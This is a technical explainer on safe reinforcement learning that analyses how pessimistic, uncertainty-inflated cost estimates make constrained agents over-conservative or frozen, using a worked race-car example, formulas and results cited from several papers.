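# Over-conservatism from pessimistic cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

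## What a pessimistic cost estimate is and why agents use one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called cost, which measures harm, and limits how much cost the agent may incur. To stay under the limit, the agent has to predict cost before it acts, and its predictions are least reliable where it has the least data. A pessimistic cost estimate is the predicted cost plus a margin that grows with the agent's uncertainty. The margin prevents accidents, but it also makes the agent avoid some safe behaviour. The agent's over-conservatism is the return it loses by avoiding that behaviour.

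### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the environment responds with a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ and a next state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C .$$

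$J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $C$ the cost limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. Authors often drop it when episodes have a fixed length. A violation is a policy, or a single episode, whose true cost exceeds $C$. Since the limit applies to the expected cost, a policy can meet it even if some of its episodes exceed it.

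*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The arithmetic below uses an invented, simpler version of that task, in which every collision costs 1 and the limit is $C=0.5$, or one collision in every two runs on average. Collisions are kept out of the reward because the designer would otherwise have to decide how much progress offsets a collision, and a fast enough route could then make up for a crash.

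### Why plans look safer than they are

Many safe agents are model-based. They fit a transition model to recorded experience (which state follows which action), simulate candidate plans in it, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the model were exact, this would select the best candidate within the limit. But a model fitted to finite data has errors, and they don't cancel out in the chosen plans, because the optimiser favours plans whose return is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated.

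Suppose the car can choose among 200 fast lines that cut close to a tire, each with a true cost of 0.8 collisions per run. The model's cost error on any one line follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. A line looks safe only if the model underestimates its cost by at least two standard deviations, which has a 2.3% chance of happening. If the errors are independent, four or five of the 200 lines will look safe on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. The optimizer picks one of those, because no line that is really safe is as fast. The model is unbiased on each line, yet it understates the cost of the chosen one by at least 0.3, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

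*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on cost directly. In each of 30 rounds, an agent in an 8×8 gridworld with randomly drawn rewards and costs solved the constrained problem exactly inside its learned model, acted on the solution and refitted the model. Its policies therefore always met the cost limit in the model. Over 100 such worlds, the agent without a penalty ended up close to the best possible policy, but it committed more violations along the way than any version with a penalty.

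Most of the other evidence concerns reward, where the same selection inflates predicted return. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot-arm planner whose model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. Ordinary validation may do little to reveal such errors. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a learned reward scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward.

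*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite of their true order, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The theorem is about an expected discounted sum of a per-step signal, which is also the form of $J_c$, so it should carry over to rankings by cost. It does not determine the size of the error, so the model may misrank two policies by only a small margin.

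The gap between predicted and actual return varies a good deal in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap on a swing-up task, probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a robot navigation benchmark, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner overestimated its return, by about 2.1 units when planning ten steps ahead and about 2.5 when planning thirty. Some of that overestimate is deliberate, because the planners score the end of each plan with a value function designed to overestimate, and the ten-step figure pools a different set of models. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that planning further ahead increases the error.

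An agent can correct its model by collecting data where the model went wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* did this, and fine-tuning on the planner's own failed attempts raised success in the harder cube setting from 66.6% to 84.8% for one of its two world models. A missed grasp does little harm, but each failure by an agent under a cost limit may be an accident, so the agent has to be cautious before it has the data.

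### Measuring what the agent has not learned

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. If the car has never crossed a certain patch of floor, its uncertainty about the grip there is epistemic. If the grip changes from run to run for no visible reason, that variation is aleatoric. The expected cost $J_c$ already averages over aleatoric randomness, so in principle the surcharge should depend only on epistemic uncertainty.

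When there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can estimate its uncertainty by counting how often each action appears in each state. Ma and colleagues let uncertainty shrink as $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, so a hundred times as much data on that pair cuts the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

Counting visits to states is useless when no state repeats exactly, as with joint angles or camera images. A Bayesian model instead keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and narrows it as data arrive. For small problems, the usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives the standard deviation of each prediction in closed form. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) used one for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart.

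For larger problems, most people train an ensemble, which is several neural networks fitted separately to the same task. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the spread of their predictions (ensemble disagreement) serves as the uncertainty estimate. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the ensemble and report that it was reliable in their experiments. The networks can also predict long-run totals directly, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty on the variance of such value estimates. The counterpart for cost is a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking an action in a state.

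Ensembles do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. If each network also predicts noise, the ensemble's total variance blends both, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out. Papers also disagree about which kind is penalized by MOPO, a widely copied 2020 method for learning from fixed datasets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty as epistemic, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists the original MOPO paper among those that treat it as aleatoric. Ma and colleagues used MOPO's estimator in their experiments on robot states. It measures the largest noise level that any one network predicts, not how much the networks disagree. It is worth checking which quantity an agent's code computes, because a penalty on true noise will not fade however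 much data the agent collects.

### The penalty and its guarantee

Whatever the estimator, the general form is

$$\tilde c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $u$ the estimated epistemic uncertainty and $\kappa$ the penalty weight. Murphy gives the mirror image for reward, $r-\lambda u$, which is common in learning from fixed datasets. As and colleagues start from a different definition: the agent keeps a set of models that the data have not ruled out and charges each policy its highest cost under any of them. Finding that worst model is intractable in general, and Wendl and colleagues prove that a penalty of the form above, with a suitable weight, is an upper bound on the worst-case cost.

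In the car example, we treat each route as a single action, with $u=1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ runs and $\kappa=1$. The car has taken the wide detour 400 times, so $u=0.05$ and the predicted cost rises from 0.10 to 0.15. It has tried the gap between two tires only four times, so $u=0.5$ and the predicted cost rises from 0.20 to 0.70. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the agent takes the detour.

| Route | Return | True cost | Predicted cost | Earlier runs | Inflated cost, κ = 1 | Within the limit? |
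|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Wide detour | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 400 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Gap between tires | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.70 | No |
| Close to a tire | 14 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.95 | No |

Without the penalty, the agent would have driven close to the tire because the predicted cost of 0.45 is under the limit, but the actual cost would have exceeded the limit.

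If the penalty is at least as large as the error in the model's cost prediction, a plan's inflated cost is never below its true cost. Any plan whose inflated cost is within the limit therefore has a true cost within the limit too.

Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for finite problems, using visit counts, and it holds with any chosen probability below 1. For continuous states, As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie inside its uncertainty band everywhere. A Gaussian process satisfies this assumption under smoothness conditions, but a freshly initialised neural network does not. In their image-based tasks, As and colleagues therefore let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to respect the safety limit. The penalty the proofs require is also often too large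 to use unchanged.

Experiments on small problems give good support to the basic claim that pessimism keeps an agent safe while it learns. On the pendulum and cart tasks, As and colleagues' agent incurred no cost during learning, while the same agent without pessimism was unsafe.

### The price, and what counts as over-conservatism

In the table, pessimism also rules out a safe route, the gap between the tires. The model's prediction for the gap was exactly right, but the agent couldn't tell that estimate from the badly wrong one for the route close to the tire. Both estimates rest on four runs, so both are raised by the same amount. To cover the error of 0.35 on the close route, $\kappa$ has to be at least 0.7, and at 0.7 the estimate for the gap rises to 0.55 and fails. A weight of 0.6 would happen to classify all four routes correctly, but without a guarantee.

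Over-conservatism is the return lost because the agent rejects behaviour that would in truth have met the cost limit. With $\tilde J_c$ for the expected total of the inflated cost, as the agent computes it in its model, one can write the loss as

$$\max_{\pi:\;J_c(\pi)\le C} J_r(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi:\;J_c(\pi)\le C,\;\tilde J_c(\pi)\le C} J_r(\pi).$$

The first term is the best return of any policy whose true cost meets the limit. The second is the best return of any such policy that also passes the pessimistic test and so belongs to the safe set, which grows as data come in. For the car, the difference is $10-6=4$. The close route's return of 14 is not counted because the agent was right to give that route up.

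This choice of comparison changes how one reads published results. Ma and colleagues set a simulated running robot a speed limit at half the speed an unconstrained expert reached, which gave a cost limit of 152. An unconstrained learner with ten times as much experience earned a return of 2,791 at a cost of 297, while their penalised agent earned 1,456 at a cost of 144. The penalised agent's return was 48% lower, but this is not evidence of over-conservatism, because the unconstrained learner far exceeded the cost limit. The same caution applies to As and colleagues, who remark that pessimism leaves their pendulum agent with a lower reward than its rivals. Those rivals were unsafe during learning, so the shortfall may include both reward that any safe agent would have to give up and reward lost needlessly.

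In their theory, Wendl and colleagues define regret as the gap in return between the agent's policy and the best policy that meets the limit under the true dynamics, which is the right comparison. For an agent that keeps to the limit, the loss from over-conservatism can't exceed regret, which also includes losses from other causes, such as unfinished training. Their race car gives a rough idea of how large the loss can be. It started with a cautious policy prepared in a simulator, and after training on the real track it earned about twice the reward while still meeting the constraint. The starting policy therefore missed at least half of the reward it could have earned safely, although some of that loss may have come from the simulator's inaccuracy rather than from caution.

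Slack is the cost limit minus the cost the agent actually incurs. An agent can have slack without being over-conservative. The car has a slack of 0.40 on the detour and 0.30 on the route through the gap between the tires, but taking the gap involves zero over-conservatism because no safe route earns a higher reward.

In the extreme case, called freezing, the agent does almost nothing and incurs almost no cost. If $\kappa$ is raised to 10 in the example, even the detour has an inflated cost of 0.60 after 400 runs. Standing still is then the only option within the limit, with a return of 0 and a slack of 0.5.

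## How an inflated cost estimate stops an agent

With a penalty weight of 10, the car in the earlier example could only stand still. The penalty raises the predicted cost of moving, so the agent's rule for choosing actions leads it to do very little, even though its code contains no instruction to stop. How this happens depends on whether the agent filters candidate plans against the cost limit or trains a policy against a safety critic.

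### Fewer plans pass the test

Raising κ removes the car's routes from the safe set one at a time. The ranges below are calculated from the costs and run counts already given.

| Penalty weight κ | Best route within the inflated limit | Return | True cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Close to a tire | 14 | 0.80 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | Gap between tires | 10 | 0.20 |
| Above 0.6, up to 8 | Wide detour | 6 | 0.10 |
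| Above 8, up to 50 | Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50 | None | – | – |

The return falls in steps. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 loses 4 units, while going from 1 to 7 loses nothing. (An agent that may pick its route at random would lose return more gradually, because it could still take the gap on some runs.)

If an agent instead subtracts the penalty from reward, its loss is bounded. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the standard result that, where the uncertainty estimate is valid, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the penalty that the best policy would accumulate. A hard cost limit has no such bound in general. At κ = 0.61, the estimated cost of driving through the gap between the tires exceeds the limit by only 0.005, but the car can't use that route at all.

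The penalty in Ma and colleagues' safety proof is so large that it can easily empty the safe set. For a finite problem it uses

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The formula bounds the distance between the learned and the true distribution of the next state, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their gridworld has 64 states and 4 actions, so with $\delta=0.05$

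$$u=\sqrt{\frac{8\,\ln 20{,}480}{n}}\approx\frac{8.9}{\sqrt n}.$$

Getting $u$ down to 0.1 takes about 7,900 visits to a single state-action pair. The training run collected 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 for each of the 256 pairs. At 59 visits the formula gives 1.16, which is more than the maximum possible distance, so even at the end of training the bound rules out nothing for a pair with an average number of visits.

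The proof then multiplies $u$ by $\gamma\beta$, where $\beta$ must be at least the largest long-run cost of any policy from any state. Costs in these worlds average about 0.25 per step, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a discounted total is up to 100 times the per-step figure, so $\beta$ must be roughly 25 or more. The cost limit is 0.1, which looks like a per-step average because the reported costs and returns would be implausibly low as totals. On that reading, a plan with no predicted cost meets the limit only if $0.99\times25\times u\le0.1$. That requires $u\le0.004$, or about 4.9 million visits to a typical pair on its path.

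Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained problem "might admit no solutions" under this penalty. In their experiments they used $\kappa/\sqrt n$ instead. To find a starting weight, their program took a high κ, such as 10, and halved it until the constrained problem had a solution. The largest fixed weight in their gridworld comparison was 0.1, which is 89 times smaller than 8.9 even before the factor $\gamma\beta$. With that weight the agent earned 0.454, about 8% less than a version that adjusted κ by feedback and committed no violations. An agent can therefore lose fairly little reward when its safe set shrinks without emptying.

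When the cost limit is zero, adding any positive amount to every plan's estimated cost rules out every plan. Ma and colleagues' racing task has such a limit because the car must never skid. Their agent adds the uncertainty to a skid classifier's score and converts the sum to 0 or 1, so a confident prediction of no skid can still count as zero cost.

### When the planner falls back on the lowest cost

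An agent has to act even if no plan passes. For their robot tasks, Ma and colleagues used the constrained cross-entropy method. The planner draws 500 action sequences of 30 steps from a normal distribution and simulates each one. It keeps 50 of them, called elites, refits the distribution to those and samples again, for five rounds in all.

If at least 50 sequences meet the inflated limit, the elites are the 50 with the highest predicted return. If fewer do, the elites are the 50 with the lowest inflated cost, regardless of predicted return. The planner uses this fallback even when many sequences pass. Suppose 40 of the 500 sequences pass and take the car through the gap between the tires. The planner still ranks all 500 by inflated cost, and 50 sequences in which the car barely moves are enough to displace the 40 good ones. Later rounds then sample around those 50. If enough of the new sequences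 pass, the planner ranks by return again, but by then it is choosing only among sequences in which the car barely moves.

Some versions switch later. The method in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) keeps whatever plans pass, even a single one, and ranks by cost only when none does. *SafeDreamer* (2023), an agent that plans inside a learned world model, uses the constrained cross-entropy method and has a setting for the desired number of safe plans. A higher number makes the fallback more frequent, so it's worth checking in an agent's configuration.

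Familiar, often inactive behaviour usually has the lowest inflated cost. When κ is large, $\kappa u$ outweighs the predicted cost, so ranking plans by inflated cost is close to ranking them by familiarity. In Ma and colleagues' running task, the predicted cost also favours inactivity, because cost there is speed. With κ fixed at 10, their simulated robot ended training with a return of −36.5 and a cost of 5.4 against a limit of 152. Random actions had a slightly higher return (−29.3) and about ten times the cost, so the robot had frozen in the strict sense. With κ at 1 the robot ran, with a return of 1,093 and a cost of 111. That return was about a quarter lower than that of the version with feedback. Ma and colleagues don't report how often fewer than 50 plans passed, so the fallback is a likely but undemonstrated cause of the freezing.

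*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to single actions. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its current policy and checks whether the predicted failure probability of any is below a threshold. If none is, it takes the action with the lowest prediction. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the allowed failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training. It starts at zero and turns negative after any round with too many failures, when no true probability could be below it. Yet the agents learned their tasks about as well as unconstrained ones. One plausible reason is that all the candidates come from a policy trained for reward, so even the least risky one tends to help with the task. A planner that samples from a broad distribution lacks this bias toward useful actions.

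A planner that puts constraints first can stall even with perfect predictions. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) gave constrained cross-entropy exact constraint margins and no uncertainty penalty. In their two-dimensional world, a forbidden region lies across the only permitted lane to the goal. The planner respected both constraints in all 20 runs but never reached the goal. Stalling was correct there because every path to the goal broke a constraint, but an inflated cost produces the same behaviour when a path is open. The planner can also make partial progress. In their block-pushing task, it did well when the goal was near and fell further short as they moved the goal away.

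### Small surcharges add up

Most penalties apply at every step, while the limit applies to the total. With a constant uncertainty $u$, a plan of $H$ steps carries a surcharge of

$$\kappa u\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t=\kappa u\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a per-step surcharge of $\kappa u$ adds up to $11.4\,\kappa u$ over 12 steps, $26\,\kappa u$ over 30 steps and $100\,\kappa u$ over a task without end. A surcharge of 0.02 is one-fiftieth of the cost of a collision, but over 30 steps it adds up to 0.52, which alone exceeds the car's limit of 0.5. The route through the gap between the tires has a predicted cost of 0.20, which leaves 0.30 for the surcharge. The surcharge can therefore be at most 0.0115 per step if the route takes 30 steps, or 0.003 if the agent plans over an endless task.

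In the theory, the horizon also affects the penalty through its weight, κ. A wrong prediction at one step can put the agent in an unexpected state, and every later predicted cost may then be wrong too. The weight in Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem therefore contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. Together with the sum over steps, this multiplies the uncertainty by 9,900. At $\gamma=0.9$ the combined factor is 90, so raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the penalty 110 times as large.

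A straight sum assumes that every error is in the harmful direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, so their total over 30 undiscounted steps would be about 5.5 times the error from one step, instead of 30 times. But an agent can't just use the smaller figure, because a model that is wrong in one state tends to be wrong in the same way in the next.

Liu and colleagues' planner is stricter still, because it takes the highest cost that any network in its ensemble predicts at each step and adds these up. If five networks each predict one collision, but at five different steps, the total before discounting is 5, although no single network predicts more than 1. The limit is zero collisions, so one false alarm from one network at one step is enough to reject a plan. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per step, the planner would reject 26% of safe 30-step plans. It would still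 have many safe plans to choose from, which may be why the agent learned its tasks with few violations.

Pessimism added to the cost estimate at each step accumulates, so it mostly penalises plans that spend many steps in unfamiliar states. The agent may still visit those states briefly, so it usually earns a lower return but keeps acting. It stops only when the added pessimism on every useful plan is large enough to rule that plan out.

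### When the critic's slopes mislead the policy

Agents without a planner usually adjust their policy by following slopes. A reward critic $Q_R$ predicts future reward, a safety critic $Q_C$ predicts future cost, and each update moves the policy's action in the direction

$$\nabla_a Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\nabla_a Q_C(s,a),$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight on cost. Only the slope of the safety critic matters here. A critic that overestimates the cost of every action by exactly 3 leaves the update unchanged, although it would still make actions fail a fixed threshold.

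Inflating cost estimates does harm when it changes the differences between actions. Suppose a critic predicts a 0.05 probability of failure for one action and 0.40 for another. If training for caution adds 6 to the log-odds of both, the predictions become 0.955 and 0.996, and the difference shrinks from 0.35 to 0.04. Both actions now look almost certain to fail, and the policy gets hardly any signal about which is better.

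Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic inflates its risk estimates through an extra term in training, not by adding a constant. The term raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the stored data. The inflation therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, and no separate uncertainty estimate limits it to states where the critic is unsure.

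Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that pessimistic cost critics make it hard to distinguish dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. They compared maps of predicted and true cost in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Their own critic is conservative mainly where its cost estimates are uncertain or high.

| Error in the cost map (lower is better) | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Bethell and colleagues' critic |
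|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: slopes of the map | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Contrast: separation of hazards from safe areas | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Entropy: concentration of the predicted hazards | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

The conservative critic had the worst slopes, although the spread of ±1.37 makes it uncertain whether it really ranks below the standard critic. It also had the lowest contrast error. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to uniform inflation, but adding the same amount everywhere would not change the contrast, and a flat map would have almost none. The numbers fit better with a critic that separates hazards from safe ground on average but has slopes in the wrong places.

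Distorted slopes did little visible damage to the policy on that task. During training, the agent with the conservative critic earned 8.65, close to the 8.84 earned with the new critic. The agent with the standard critic earned only 7.54, even though that critic had a smaller gradient error. The cost maps are therefore good evidence that conservative critics distort slopes, but weak evidence that the distortion reduces return. If the slopes vanish, the policy should stop improving and stay roughly as it is, which would leave the agent inactive only if it was inactive already.

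### A high multiplier makes it worse

A large multiplier λ can let a small error in the safety critic reverse the agent's direction. Suppose the reward slope towards the goal is 1, and the safety critic adds a false slope of 0.3 in the opposite direction because the ground ahead is unfamiliar. At λ = 1, the net slope is 0.7 towards the goal. At λ = 4, the same error makes the net slope 0.2 away from the goal.

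Whether an inflated estimate affects the multiplier λ depends on which cost is used to update it. Bethell and colleagues use measured cost, so λ rises after episodes over the limit and falls after episodes under it. A frozen agent is under the limit, so λ should fall until the agent moves again. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add the critic's inflated estimate to the measured failure rate, so λ can rise even when the agent is actually within its limit. If every policy exceeds the limit under the inflated estimate, nothing stops λ from growing. Reward then has little effect on the update, and the policy minimises predicted cost, much like a planner in its fallback.

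A limit of zero blocks the recovery even when λ follows measured cost, because cost can't fall below the limit, so λ never comes down. Ma and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, a standard agent with a multiplier and no uncertainty penalty, on their racing task. The agent ended up stationary, with a return of −3.2. Its violation count was 101.3 at both 200,000 and one million steps, so it probably stood still for most of the time in between.

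Bethell and colleagues' results on two button tasks also suggest that the multiplier can make an agent freeze. A car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5, and the researchers ran each trained agent ten times. On the easier task, two methods that use a multiplier without a conservative critic, PID-Lagrangian and RCPO, had zero cost, almost zero reward and no successes. The agent with a standard safety critic succeeded in half of its runs, also at zero cost, so a safe policy with a better return existed and the two frozen agents were over-conservative. On the harder task, the agent with the standard critic froze too. The agent with the conservative critic, the most pessimistic in the comparison, succeeded in 80% of runs, but its average cost was 14.1, nearly three times the limit. A multiplier that follows measured cost should eventually have let the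 frozen agents move, so something else may also have kept them still.

A large weight also amplifies noise. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the policy's gradient and lead to overly conservative behaviour. With λ at 10, random error in the cost slope counts ten times as much against the reward slope. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' upper bound on lost return includes a term proportional to the average multiplier over training, and this term doesn't shrink if λ stays high. The bound therefore allows for this kind of slow learning but doesn't prove that it occurs. In their experiments, stricter limits did slow the growth of reward.

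### What the agent can still do

An agent usually freezes because a rule makes it ignore reward, such as the planner's fallback or a Lagrange multiplier that keeps growing. A smaller safe set, a longer horizon or a distorted critic first lowers the agent's return. These lead to freezing only if they trigger such a rule or if inaction is the only option left within the cost limit.

The agent must also be able to stand still at low cost. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' planner stalled because a zero action kept the vehicle where it was, within both constraints. The planner did not stall in a version with inertia, where a moving object keeps moving. In a system with inertia, a strong penalty may instead favour whatever manoeuvre the agent knows best.

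A designer can also choose what the agent does when no action passes the cost check. Wendl and colleagues' agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, and switches to a cautious policy prepared in advance when the total reaches the limit. For the rest of the episode, it earns at least that policy's return. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the return lost through these switches shrinks as the model improves, under assumptions that include a best policy that stays strictly below the limit.

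*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) criticises constrained cross-entropy for treating estimated costs as exact. The paper's planner sets its thresholds from the learned policy's plans and falls back on those plans if no candidate does better. This avoids the bias towards inactivity, but the agent's safety then depends on the learned policy, whose plans may exceed the cost limit.

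## Telling over-conservatism from other causes of low return

Problems unrelated to pessimism can also freeze an agent or lower its return. The cost limit may be too tight for the task, or the Lagrange multiplier may have overshot. The agent may never have learned the task, or the reward may be so sparse that the agent has never found any. Even when the penalty causes the low return, the problem may be a miscalibrated uncertainty estimate rather than κ. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

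### Freezing without pessimism

Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten times in deployment on the two button tasks, with a limit of 5.0. These runs are a good reason not to infer pessimism from an agent's inactivity.

| Agent | Deliberately pessimistic? | CarButton1: reward, cost, success | CarButton2: reward, cost, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Lagrangian | No | 0.07, 0.00, 0% | 0.07, 0.00, 0% |
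| RCPO | No | −0.01, 0.00, 0% | −5.30, 101.80, 30% |
| Standard safety critic | No | 2.63, 0.00, 50% | 0.11, 0.00, 0% |
| Conservative critic | Yes | 3.96, 7.90, 70% | 6.33, 14.10, 80% |
| Bethell and colleagues' critic | Yes, where uncertain or costly | 6.41, 15.90, 100% | 8.51, 13.60, 100% |

All four results in which an agent froze came from agents without deliberate pessimism, and both pessimistic agents kept moving. RCPO, which learns a multiplier and includes the cost in the reward, froze on one task and drove recklessly on the other.

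These tasks use a dense reward. At each step the car earns an amount proportional to how much closer it has moved to the button, so the total over an episode is proportional to its net progress. A reward of 0.07 therefore means the car ended about as far from the button as it started. A car driving in circles would score the same as one that stayed still, so it's worth checking the actions before calling an agent frozen.

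The standard critic's agent may have frozen because of a fixed threshold. In the training loop that Bethell and colleagues describe, when an action's predicted cost is above 0.3, the agent generates several random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, regardless of reward. They list this threshold among the settings for safety critics generally. If the standard critic's agent used it too, the agent could stall even without inflated cost estimates.

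The successful agents' costs are harder to interpret. On CarButton1, Bethell and colleagues' own agent has a mean cost of 15.9 with a standard error of about 9, so ten runs are only weak evidence that its mean exceeds the limit of 5.0. The unit of cost is also unclear. The paper's appendix gives a cost of 0.2 per hazard contact, which would make a mean over ten runs a multiple of 0.02. Yet all 27 non-zero mean costs in the deployment results for the four car tasks are multiples of 0.1, which suggests a cost of 1 per contact. If the limit assumes 0.2 per contact but the published costs assume 1, the conservative critic's 14.1 on CarButton2 becomes 2.8, which is within the limit. In that case a safe and useful policy existed, and the frozen agents on that task were over-conservative. If the published costs and the limit use the same scale, no agent in the comparison both met the limit on CarButton2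 and pressed the button.

On Ma and colleagues' racing task, the PPO-Lagrangian agent stayed still even though it had no uncertainty penalty. Its return was −3.2 at a cost of 0.0, while a random policy had a return of 3.9 at a cost of 159.3. The planner with κ fixed at 10 also stalled, with a return of 1.0 and a cost of 0.4. The two agents' behavior looks similar, although only the planner was pessimistic. FOCOPS also had no uncertainty penalty, but it reached a return of 23.4 at a cost of 0.8, so omitting the penalty does not by itself make an agent freeze.

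### Measure the slack

Subtracting the trained agent's mean cost, measured without exploration noise, from the limit shows how much of the limit the agent leaves unused. The measurement needs enough episodes to make the standard error small compared with the limit, and the measured cost and the limit must use the same cost per event and the same discounting.

Negative slack means a violation, and a smaller penalty would probably make the violation worse. Slack near zero makes over-conservatism less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the wide detour in the car example had a true and predicted cost of 0.44. Adding the penalty of 0.05 would bring the estimate to 0.49, which would still pass, and the slack would be only 0.06. The car would still give up the route between the tires, which is safer and faster.

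Large slack is a reason to continue with the other checks, but it proves little alone. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents without any uncertainty penalty on eight standard tasks. On PointCircle1, a robot-navigation task with a cost limit of 25, one agent had a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.16. Another had a cost of 23.37 and a return of 46.10. The first agent's slack of about 20 therefore reduced its return by about 2% at most, which is less than the spread between training runs.

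An agent that has not yet learned its task can also stay well below its cost limit. After 100,000 steps on Ma and colleagues' running task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 670 and a cost of 97.6, against a limit of 152. Ordinary PPO, which has no limit, had the same return and cost at that point, so the constraint had not affected learning. After a million steps, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 1,437 at a cost of 150.7, just under the limit. Training without a limit is a useful comparison in a simulator but hardly practical on a real robot.

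When the cost limit is zero, as on the racing task, slack can't be positive, so the diagnosis has to rely on the other checks.

### Compare the two cost predictions on rejected plans

A planner can record three numbers for each plan it rejects: the predicted return, the unpenalised predicted cost and the inflated cost, which includes the penalty. Only plans with a higher predicted return than the chosen plan matter. If a plan's unpenalised cost exceeds the limit, the agent would have rejected it even without the penalty. If the unpenalised cost is within the limit but the inflated cost is above it, the penalty alone caused the rejection.

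The log should cover the first round of sampling and record how many plans passed the cost check, because later rounds of constrained cross-entropy search only around the plans kept earlier. If the count is between 1 and 49 under Ma and colleagues' settings, the fallback rule and the penalty both contribute to the low return. Where cost is a yes-or-no prediction, as in their racing task, the log should include the classifier's score before and after the agent adds uncertainty to it.

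An agent without a planner has no list of rejected plans. One substitute is to train an ordinary safety critic on the same data and compare its estimates with the pessimistic critic's for a range of actions in each visited state. For the actions the agent took, the estimates can also be checked against the costs that followed, if those costs are discounted by the same factor the critic uses. Bethell and colleagues used a factor of 0.95, which reduces the weight of a collision 50 steps ahead to about 8%.

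If the agent rejects many attractive plans only because of the penalty, pessimism is restricting it, but those plans may still be unsafe. In the car example with κ = 1, the penalty is the only reason the agent rejects both the safe gap between the tires and the unsafe route close to a tire, and the logged costs aren't enough to tell which one is safe.

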